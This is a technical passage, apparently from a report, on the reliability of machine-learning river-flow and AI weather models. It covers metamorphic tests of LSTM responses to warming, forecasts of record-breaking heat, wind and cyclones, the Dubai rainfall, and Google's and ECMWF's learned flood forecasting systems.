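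Retraining part of the network on seasonal weather forecasts made its long-range forecasts worse. Because there were so few weather forecasts, the team trained on the average of each one's 51 versions. Beyond 31 days, the retrained network's $F_1$ score was zero, meaning it forecast no low-flow day correctly. Averaging the versions removes most of the unusually dry weather that a low-flow forecast depends on.

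### Changing one input at a time

No gauge has measured a river's flow in a climate 4°C warmer, but hydrologists can change one of a model's inputs and check the direction of its response, as the *HydroTuring* benchmark does. Software engineers developed this method, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows. Yang and Chui (2021), in *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, applied it to learned hydrological models and found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the consistency of its responses.

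Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, made two changes to the weather of US catchments, adding 10% to all rain and snow in one run and 1°C to every day's temperature in another:

$$\Delta Q_P = Q(1.1P,\,T) - Q(P,\,T), \qquad \Delta Q_T = Q(P,\,T+1) - Q(P,\,T)$$

$Q$ is the flow a model simulates from precipitation $P$ and temperature $T$. More rain should raise the flow. In a snow-free catchment, warming should lower the flow because more water evaporates, especially in summer. In a snowy catchment, warming should raise the flow in winter and early spring, when more snow melts and more precipitation falls as rain, and lower it later because the snow runs out sooner.

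They tested an LSTM trained on 671 catchments and two conceptual models, HBV and a version of GR4J with a snow routine, which they calibrated one river at a time. They examined 12 catchments where every model had an NSE above 0.8 in the calibration years, so that a bad fit couldn't explain a bad response. These are the results for the eight catchments with the clearest expectations:

| Catchments | Change | Conceptual models | LSTM |
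|---|---|---|---|
| Warm lowland | 10% more rain | More flow, as expected | More flow, by a similar amount |
| Warm lowland | 1°C warmer | Less flow, as expected | Often more flow, especially during floods |
| High and snowy | 10% more precipitation | More flow, as expected | More flow, but a smaller and smoother change |
| High and snowy | 1°C warmer | More flow, then less, as expected | The same pattern, but smaller and smoother |

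Reichert and colleagues then retrained the LSTM to find the cause of its response in the lowlands. Removing catchment descriptions such as mean elevation didn't solve the problem, but removing high catchments from the training set did. As they cut the set to 515, 361 and finally 211 low-lying catchments, the response to warming changed from mostly positive to mostly negative. All versions fitted the measured flows very well, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

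A plausible explanation is that warm days in the mountains melt snow and raise rivers, and the pooled network carried some of that pattern over to rivers without snow. In this case, more diverse training data made the network worse. But further cuts to the training set reduced its accuracy, so simply using less data isn't the remedy.

The experiment covers only four lowland catchments, but a larger study found the same fault. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* examined LSTMs that scored well on 672 catchments in the United States and Canada. It computed impulse response functions, which show how a brief change in one input affects the simulated flow on each following day. In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. In snowy catchments, the networks treated potential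 evaporation, the amount of water the air would take up from a surface that never dried out, as a cause of snowmelt. Short warm spells are part of ordinary weather, so unfamiliar inputs are a less convincing explanation for these errors than for errors in a test with 4°C of warming.

### Evaporation learned from temperature

A network can also get the direction right and the amount wrong. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested this on 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, using two formulas for potential evaporation. Hamon's formula uses only temperature and the number of daylight hours $H$. The Priestley–Taylor formula is based on the energy that reaches the surface:

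$$E_{\mathrm{H}} = 35.8\,H\,\frac{e_s(T)}{T+273.2}, \qquad E_{\mathrm{PT}} = 1.1\,\frac{\Delta(T)}{\Delta(T)+\gamma}\,\frac{R_n}{\lambda}$$

Here $e_s$ is the vapour pressure of saturated air, $\Delta$ is the rate at which it rises with temperature, and $\gamma$ is nearly constant. The last fraction is the net radiation expressed as the depth of water it could evaporate. If a day warms from 10 to 14°C and the radiation stays the same, Hamon's estimate rises by 28% and the Priestley–Taylor estimate by about 10%. The two formulas give similar values in today's climate because warm days are usually sunny, but Hamon's formula overestimates the increase under warming.

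Wi and Steinschneider trained each model twice, once with each formula, and then raised all temperatures by 4°C without changing rain or sunshine. A model that relates evaporation to its real causes should lose much less water with the Priestley–Taylor values. These are the median changes in mean flow:

| Model | Hamon | Priestley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Three conceptual models (HBV, Sacramento, HYMOD) | −17% to −25% | −6% to −9% |
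| LSTM | Within the same range | −20% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Smaller loss than the conceptual models | Larger loss than the conceptual models |
| Mass-conserving LSTM with an evaporation limit | Close to the conceptual models | Close to the conceptual models |

The plain LSTM predicted about the same water loss with either formula. It had evidently learned to infer evaporation directly from temperature. It was also much more accurate on rivers left out of training, with a median KGE of 0.72 in the test years, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for conceptual models that used parameters from a nearby river.

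A second LSTM, trained on 531 catchments across the United States, did no better. On the catchments around the Great Lakes it predicted a median loss of 25%. To explain this, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of US catchments with nearly equal rainfall. A catchment 4°C warmer than its pair had about 20% less flow and about 20% more potential evaporation, but it also received about 9% more sunshine. If a single catchment warms by 4°C with no extra sunshine, potential evaporation rises by only 9 to 14%. The predictions of a network trained on the differences between places therefore include some of the effect of sunshine in the effect of temperature. The records of a single river don't help the network separate the two, because daily temperature and sunshine typically have a correlation of 0.85.

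The evaporation limit is a small change to the mass-conserving LSTM. That network discards water through a trash cell. In the new version, any discarded water above the day's potential evaporation goes back to the river:

$$Q_t = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} h_{k,t} + \max(0,\; h_{n,t} - E_t)$$

Here $h_{n,t}$ is the water that the trash cell releases and $E_t$ is the potential evaporation. The limit barely reduced accuracy on the rivers left out of training, where the median KGE was 0.71. It also brought the discarded water much closer to satellite-based estimates of evaporation, although those estimates rely on the Priestley–Taylor formula too. However, it rules out other losses, such as leakage to deep groundwater, which is one of the processes that hydrologists suspect in the Millennium Drought.

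Reichert and colleagues, who include Chaopeng Shen of the Penn State hybrid group, suggest hybrids as a remedy but didn't test one. In a hybrid built on HBV, water that evaporates can't reach the river, so warming should reduce the flow if the parameters stay fixed. But the network also uses temperature to set the daily parameters, which could offset part of the effect. The size of the loss depends on the formula for potential evaporation. Both studies by Feng and colleagues used a temperature-based formula that is less sensitive to temperature than Hamon's.

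### Training on many climates

A 2022 experiment by Wi and Steinschneider gave further support for diverse training. They trained an LSTM on 15 Californian catchments and then raised the input temperatures by 1 to 4°C. Its average NSE was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best of three traditional models. But in six of the 15 catchments it predicted that a larger share of the rain would become river flow as the climate warmed, which none of the traditional models did. In a differential split-sample test, with training on the 15 coldest years and testing on the 10 warmest, the LSTM's average NSE was still 0.79. A type of model can therefore do well on such a test and still respond wrongly to greater warming.

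The LSTM trained on 531 US catchments made this error in only 27 of them, or 5%. Nine of the 27 had permanent snow or ice on more than 1% of their area, so extra melt could raise their flow for a while. Others, in southern California and Arizona, had little or no snow, and Wi and Steinschneider could not think of a physical cause.

The study also tested whether simulated evaporation would reduce the network's errors under warming. When the network had to predict evaporation as well as flow, it learned to do so almost perfectly, but the errors remained. The errors disappeared when the network received evaporation from the Sacramento model as an input, but became more common when the evaporation came from either of the other two traditional models.

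Diverse training data therefore reduced errors in the direction of the change in California, introduced such errors in Reichert and colleagues' lowlands, and didn't correct the size of the loss around the Great Lakes. Kratzert and colleagues showed that pooling improves accuracy on the rivers and climates of the record, but this doesn't show that it does so beyond them. One clear advantage of the national network was that its predictions stayed stable when Wi and Steinschneider changed the descriptions of the Great Lakes catchments to match the warmer climate, whereas their regional networks predicted more flow in 15 to 40% of locations.

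### Doubts about the expected response

Metamorphic tests check whether a model responds as hydrologists expect, and that expectation may be wrong. Warming could move snowmelt from summer into winter, when little water evaporates, which would increase yearly flow. Wi and Steinschneider consider this unlikely because several studies of measured flow in the United States link warming to a decline in the share of precipitation that becomes runoff. The conceptual models aren't a reliable guide for low flows either. Under 4°C of warming with Priestley–Taylor evaporation, HBV and HYMOD mostly predicted higher low flows around the Great Lakes, while Sacramento predicted lower ones.

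Reichert and colleagues' retraining experiment depends less on such expectations. If the predicted response changes sign when the network is trained on different catchments, at least one version of the network is wrong, whatever the true response is.

The tests also create weather that doesn't occur, such as a summer 4°C warmer with the same humidity and sunshine. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that a network may respond badly to such a combination even if it would do well in a realistic future climate, and they recommend tests with climate model output. This objection is only partly valid, because climate projections show a clear rise in temperature but smaller or less certain changes in sunshine. The link between temperature and sunshine that a network learned from past data will therefore probably weaken in the real climate too.

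Some hydrologists prefer LSTMs trained on many catchments for climate projections despite these faults. A river's own record spans much less warming than is projected for the end of the century, so a conceptual model calibrated on that record also has to extrapolate, and its parameters stay fixed even if the vegetation and soil change. A network could learn the effect of such changes from catchments that are already warmer. Reichert and colleagues accept this in principle but say it needs more research. The conceptual models' plausible response to one degree of warming is limited evidence in their favour. The two that responded as expected are based on GR4J and HBV, which were among the five models that simulated too much water in the Millennium Drought.

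## AI weather models on record-breaking weather and withheld hurricanes

Most of the river models described so far used data on rain that had already fallen. A useful flood warning often has to go out before the rain falls, so any error in the rain forecast carries over into the warning, as on the Ahr. Neural networks now forecast the weather too, and some flood services use their output. If such a network underestimates a storm larger than any in its training record, even a perfect river model will underestimate the flood.

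Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model learns the step from one state of the atmosphere to the next:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

Here $x(t)$ holds temperature, wind, humidity and pressure on a global grid, $\theta$ is the set of trained weights and $\Delta t$ is usually six hours. Each output becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI weather models generally also depend on physics-based models for their starting conditions.

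### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. For every grid cell $s$ on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month $m$, they took the highest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

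$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t\,\in\,1979\text{–}2017,\; t\,\in\,m} x_{s,t}$$

Any later value above $r_{s,m}$ is a heat or wind record, and any later value below the corresponding minimum is a cold record. Because each month has its own threshold, a warm March afternoon can be a heat record in a place that is much hotter every July.

In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With 244,450 cells and two times a day, about one value in 1,100 was a heat record. The number of separate events is far smaller, because a heatwave that breaks the record in 500 cells, day and night for three days, counts as 3,000 records. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because it has large regional biases in ERA5, so their results are only indirect evidence about floods.

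Across all weather, the three AI models had smaller average wind errors than HRES, and GraphCast and FuXi had smaller average temperature errors at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a day or two ahead and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

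The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models mostly underestimated the extremes, forecasting hot records too cool and cold records too warm. For cold records, HRES's error hardly changed with the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in training. This cap is an interpretation of the errors, whereas the prediction ceiling of an LSTM follows from its equations.

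The AI models forecast too few records as well. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records based on 1979 to 2019, and counted the records in each model's forecasts:

| Records forecast for 2020 | Heat, 2 days ahead | Heat, 5 days | Heat, 10 days | Wind, 2 days | Wind, 5 days | Wind, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
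| HRES | 5,489 | 5,219 | 4,874 | 4,438 | 4,533 | 4,681 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 2,604 | 1,966 | 1,210 | 810 | 681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 3,732 | 4,100 | 1,344 | 1,369 | 1,452 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 4,143 | 1,158 | 1,096 | 795 | 38 |

ERA5 contains 7,754 heat records and 2,676 wind records for the same cells and times. GraphCast forecast half as many heat records two days ahead and a quarter as many ten days ahead.

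### Why scoring only the records can mislead

GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes, as it does in neural networks that forecast river flow. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median outcome. Both kinds of training make forecasts of rare extremes too weak. HRES simulates one possible outcome and can overestimate extremes.

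Suppose the record is 40°C, and the temperature two days ahead is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. A forecast of the average, 40°C, is off by 2 degrees either way, for a mean squared error of 4. Always forecasting 42°C gives a mean squared error of 8, because half of the days turn out 4 degrees cooler. But on the days that break the record, the second forecast is perfect and the first is 2 degrees too low. Scoring only those days therefore favors the forecast that is worse overall, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

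Selecting record days can also make the error grow with the margin. Let $\mu$ be a perfect average forecast of the outcome $Z$. Its average error over outcomes that beat the record $r$ by more than $k$ is

$$b(k) = \mu - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z > r + k] < 0$$

Raising $k$ discards the mildest of the selected outcomes, so the average error stays the same or becomes more negative. If the forecast is 39°C, the record is 40°C and the outcomes follow a normal distribution centred on the forecast with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the forecast is 1.5 degrees too low on average when the record is broken. It is 2.4 degrees too low when the record is beaten by at least 1 degree, and 3.3 when it is beaten by at least 2. These errors lie close to the straight line Zhang and colleagues found, although the example puts no cap on the forecast.

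Zhang and colleagues added checks for this problem. They counted false alarms as well as misses, and compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, even though the operational GraphCast had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. That advantage makes the result more convincing, but it weakens the explanation that GraphCast's errors come from extrapolation, because a model that underestimates events in its own training data has some other problem.

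The ranking also depends on which data count as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice in their main test, scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting analysis, meaning ECMWF's best estimate of the weather when a forecast begins. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against both. These are typical errors two days ahead on the records that ERA5 shows for 2020:

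| | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, whichever model starts from the reference data performs better. HRES leads on wind records under both references, so the wind result is more robust. Even for wind records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5 when both had forecast a record.

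### Forecasting the chance of a record

Newer AI models avoid averaging by producing dozens of different forecasts, much as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble produces 50. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, since they learn from the same data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on weather from 2022.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with the ECMWF ensemble, using a score that looks only at the part of the forecast above the record $u$:

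$$S = \int_{u}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature stays at or below $z$, and $x$ is the temperature that occurred. Lower scores are better, and the average includes every day, whether or not the record fell. Suppose the record is 40°C and a forecast gives a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 39°C. It scores 0.7² × 2 = 0.98 if the day reaches 42°C and 0.3² × 2 = 0.18 if it doesn't. If those odds are right, the average score is 0.42. Ruling out a record would average 0.60, and always forecasting 42°C would average 1.40, so exaggerating the chance of a record worsens the average score.

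The table shows how much lower the AI models' scores were than the ECMWF ensemble's, two days ahead and measured against ERA5:

| | At the record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, four models | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% |
| Cold, four models | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% |
| Wind, best three models | 16 to 19% | Still lower |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% higher | 37% higher |

The standard deviation here measures how much the local monthly extremes vary from year to year. In ten-day forecasts, the advantage on record-level heat shrank to between 2 and 10%. GenCast-mini is a reduced version of a larger model, so the full model may not have the same weakness on wind.

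The heat result is weaker than it looks. Only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the heat record by two standard deviations, and some of those belong to the same heatwave. The ECMWF ensemble forecast such heat eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so much of the AI models' gain came from fewer false alarms. For Google's WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain at the record threshold came from days when the record was not broken. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is little evidence of how well a model forecasts heat that does break the record.

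Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined those records in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 ECMWF forecasts, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. A simple statistical correction of the ECMWF ensemble, fitted on 2018 and 2019, reduced the ECMWF share to 9 to 16%, so much of that gap came from correctable bias and too narrow a range of forecasts. The AI models still predicted the probability of a record better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ECMWF ensemble by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble.

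Wessel and colleagues measured these results against the HRES analysis. Results against ERA5 were mixed, because fewer than half of the records in the HRES analysis were also records in ERA5. To resolve the disagreement, they compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations, where both AI models again beat the ensemble. About 51% of station records were above the AI models' whole forecast range, compared with 62 to 63% for the ensemble.

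The choice of record period favours the AI models in this study. Its records are relative to 1979–2017, but the 2022 version of WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, so it may have trained on hotter days at the same places. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records relative to 1979–2021. Together the two studies are good evidence that newer AI models forecast local heat records at least as well as the ECMWF ensemble of 2022, but they cover only one year and no rainfall.

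### Strong cyclones removed from training

In tests on record-breaking weather, researchers don't control what the models trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by retraining a model with the strongest storms removed. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They made five versions of the 1979–2015 training data for FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and trained five networks on each version. Each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

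The study measured storm strength by central pressure, which is lower in stronger cyclones. It counted every sample (one snapshot of the global atmosphere) with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa as containing a Category 3 to 5 cyclone. The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
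|---|---|
| Everything | Strong storms, somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of samples removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All samples with strong cyclones removed (25%) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the Western Pacific only | Many Western Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic only | Many North Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

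Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how the result in the third row could affect a warning. Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained with strong cyclones reached Category 5 pressure, but about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones first forecast that Lee would weaken, then kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. When started from storms that were already strong, these networks weakened them towards pressures in their training data.

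This failure did not show up in the usual scores, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. The forecaster's dilemma doesn't explain the failure, because all versions were tested on the same 20 storms.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and the relation between pressure and wind differs between them. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. In the Western Pacific, the networks trained without that basin's strong storms matched the fully trained ones on three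 of 13 cyclones and did worse on the rest, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks obeyed a physical law, the balance between pressure and wind in a cyclone. The fully trained networks broke it near the storm's centre about as badly as those trained without the strong storms. The failure on strong storms therefore probably came from missing examples, and adding the law to the training might not have fixed it.

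The result covers only FourCastNet and tropical cyclones. The model also had to extrapolate a long way, from Category 2 to Category 5, so one trained on Category 4 storms might have forecast slightly stronger ones. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail similarly because they learn in the same way, but confirming this would require an equally demanding experiment on those models.

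Tests of newer models on cyclones have not withheld storms in this way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over the ECMWF ensemble near cyclones than globally, which is encouraging for intense storms of familiar kinds. But models can still do worse on storms that behave unusually, even if those storms set no records. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 overall, but not on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

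### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, up to 259.5 mm of rain fell in 24 hours in the United Arab Emirates. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm, a year and a half's worth of rain. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km wide box around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the AI models' training data.

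GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi forecast about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The case shows that an AI model can forecast rain far beyond the local record, but it doesn't show an advantage for AI, because the physics-based ECMWF forecast was also quite accurate. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how AI models do this in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*.

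One possible explanation is extrapolation, in which the model predicts the large storm from smaller ones in the same place. The other is translocation, in which it applies what it learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere. The Dubai rain came from an extratropical cyclone, and the training data contained many such storms with as much rain or more between 20 and 50 degrees north. The flow of moisture towards Dubai was unprecedented there but not in that wider band.

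Because retraining GraphCast from scratch without those storms would have cost too much, the team trained the existing model further on altered data. In these data, similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the Dubai data were unchanged. The model's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm then dropped from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm, but its wind and pressure forecasts remained good and its global scores hardly changed.

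This is strong evidence that rain elsewhere shapes GraphCast's forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do without such examples, because the altered data falsely showed very moist storms bringing at most 30 mm of rain. The cyclone experiment gives better evidence on that question because it removed storms without altering any.

The cyclone and Dubai experiments help explain the conflicting results on records. The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but southern Spain often does. AI weather models typically scale each variable by its global average and spread, and GraphCast uses the same weights in every region, so 40°C in London is well within the range of temperatures in its training data. Most of the 162,751 heat records of 2020 were probably extreme for their grid cell and month but ordinary somewhere else. A test on local records therefore mostly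 measures how well a model transfers patterns between places and how much it smooths them. FourCastNet failed on the Category 5 storms, which had no counterpart anywhere in its reduced training data.

Training one river model on many catchments relies on the same kind of transfer. In both fields, it works only if the relevant physics is similar in the different places. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, also warns that a local record may have precedents in a global model's training data. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth published *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* in October 2026, and the page's longer title adds the condition "by Learning from Other Regions".

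### Rain on the scale of a catchment

Having similar storms from other regions in the training data doesn't guarantee a good rain forecast. The Dubai study also examined the five wettest extratropical storms of 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data contained extratropical storms with up to 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at 30 to 60 mm. One of the five hit Florida in December 2023.

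Squared error is again part of the cause. Suppose 100 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring valleys, each equally likely. A forecast that puts all the rain in one valley has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 20,000 if it is wrong, or 10,000 on average. A forecast of 50 mm in both has an error of 5,000 every time, so training on squared error favours the blurred forecast. If each valley can absorb 60 mm, a river model given the blurred forecast will predict no flood in either, although one of them is certain to flood. An ensemble that puts the 100 mm on one valley in half of its forecasts and on the other in the rest would show an even chance of flooding in each.

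FuXi's forecasts of the Dubai rain show similar smoothing. Its rain fields lost detail as the lead time grew. Its forecast was much too low five days ahead, but well above the local record one day ahead. The team attributes the five-day underestimate mostly to smoothing, not to the rarity of the event.

The box around Dubai covers 10,000 square kilometres, about 13 times the area that drains to the Altenahr gauge. A forecast can agree well with ERA5 over such a box and still have large errors over one catchment, since the box average of 60 mm smooths out local totals, which were well above 100 mm at some stations.

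A physics-based regional model can supply the missing detail. The 2026 review reports an experiment by Xu and colleagues on the July 2023 rainfall in North China, which exceeded 400 mm in places. They ran the regional model WRF with large-scale weather from Pangu-Weather at its edges. Forecasts of the 400 mm area were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale weather came from the US global model. Combining the two kinds of model makes sense given the other results. FourCastNet forecast the tracks of strong cyclones without having trained on any, and the altered GraphCast still got the winds over Arabia right, but the networks had trouble with peak intensity, which WRF computes from physical equations. The experiment covers only one flood and one pair of global models.

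Storms in a warmer climate are a harder test for AI weather models. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated the 2017 storm that struck the Oroville Dam area in California under past and future climates, using a physics-based model as the reference. Two early AI models, AFNO and SFNO, lost nearly all the effect of future warming within 24 hours. This result does not apply to their successors.

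### Training on storms that never happened

Giving rare events more weight in training helps only if the training data contain some. For events that have never occurred, Zhang and colleagues and the cyclone team both suggest adding simulated examples to the data. One method, ensemble boosting, restarts a physics-based simulation many times from shortly before an extreme event, changing the starting conditions slightly each time, and some of the new runs become more extreme. Another, rare-event sampling, runs many simulations at once, drops those that are not heading towards the event and copies those that are. A fast AI model could help choose which runs to keep.

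Neither team tested whether training on simulated storms improves forecasts of real ones. Sun and colleagues note that a simulated cyclone must fit into a realistic global atmosphere, or the model may learn something unphysical. They are also wary of using generative AI to make the storms, because networks that train repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered Fiona turned west and struck the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method found similar storms starting from four other hurricanes. How plausible these storms are depends on the weather model used to simulate them.

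*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested a rainfall generator, StormGen, after withholding 96 of the longest and most intense storm windows from its training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 storms from the first rainfall of each withheld window, and many were longer and more intense than anything in the training data. However, StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster would not know in advance that a storm would be extreme. The test is therefore evidence that a network can generate rain beyond its training record, which matters for estimating hazards, but not that it can predict which real storms will become extreme.

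Until such training is shown to work, Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel. The Hurricane Lee forecasts show why, since the networks trained without strong storms wrongly predicted a moderate cyclone and nothing in their output indicated the error.

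## Learned flood forecasts in public service

Google publishes river forecasts from an LSTM, and people can look them up or receive them as phone alerts. ECMWF, whose computers run the official European and global flood awareness systems, introduced its own learned river model, AIFL, in 2026. Both models use weather forecasts for future rainfall.

### Google's Flood Hub

Flood Hub, Google's public site for flood forecasts, covers river basins in more than 100 countries where the company has verified data, according to Google Research. "Virtual gauges", used where local data are scarce, bring the total to about 150 countries. Google offers this wider layer to researchers and experts. The layer includes locations where the company has not validated the model, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. Google also forecasts the risk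 of flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead with a separate method, announced in Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*.

Google's 2024 study in *Nature* made the company's river forecasts widely known, but Google has since replaced the model. The study scored forecasts of 1-, 2-, 5- and 10-year floods, and found that the old model forecast 5-year floods about as accurately as the official Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) forecast 1-year floods.

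Accuracy on 5-year floods is weak evidence of accuracy on a 100-year flood. A gauge with 30 years of data should have recorded about six 5-year floods but probably no 100-year flood, so a model can do well at the 5-year level by reproducing events that are common in its training data.

Version 2 now produces the river forecasts on Flood Hub. The model, described in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), receives 92 fixed descriptions of each catchment, such as slope and soil texture. It also uses daily weather from four sources: ECMWF's HRES forecast, Google's GraphCast forecast, satellite estimates of rainfall, and a rainfall analysis based on gauges. It processes 365 days of past weather and forecasts the daily average flow up to seven days ahead, giving a probability distribution for each day instead of a single number.

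*The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes a model in which a small network converts each weather source into a list of numbers. The model averages the lists from whichever sources are available, so it can keep running when a source fails.

To test version 2, Cohen and colleagues held back one year at a time from 2016 to 2023, together with the years on either side of it. They scored its forecasts for 1,222 rivers, first after training on data from other years for the same rivers, then after leaving the test rivers out of training. With local training data, the median NSE was 0.83 for the current day and 0.64 seven days ahead, compared with 0.48 seven days ahead without local data. Version 2 scored better overall than version 1, GloFAS and GEOGLOWS, a global system that routes ECMWF's runoff forecasts down a river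 network.

Cohen and colleagues report that version 2 extends reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with training data and by one day on rivers without local training data. They compared version 2 at each lead time with version 1's estimate for the current day, and counted a lead time as gained if a statistical test found no significant loss of accuracy. Loike and colleagues make a more modest comparison, in which the new model is about as accurate seven days ahead as the old one was five days ahead.

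None of these scores is specific to floods. In the public discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), both referees, Dai Yamazaki and Wenzhong Li, asked for evidence on flood peaks. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists in Vienna, pointed out that the 2024 study had scored floods by return period and the new one did not. They were particularly concerned about GraphCast, which improved the timing of the simulated flow but reduced its variance. Peaks are therefore probably too low at the longer lead times, where version 2 gains most.

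Li noted that Google's warning system also checks the data, forecasts water levels, maps the flooded area and sends alerts. The paper tests only the flow forecast and gives no warning thresholds, so its scores don't measure how often an alert would be right.

### ECMWF's AIFL

GloFAS and its European counterpart combine weather forecasts with process-based river models. ECMWF presents AIFL as a possible complement to them (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, *AIFL*, 2026). The model is a plain LSTM with 1,024 cells, trained on 18,588 rivers. It uses five weather variables and 203 catchment descriptions over a 180-day window, and outputs one flow for each of ten days.

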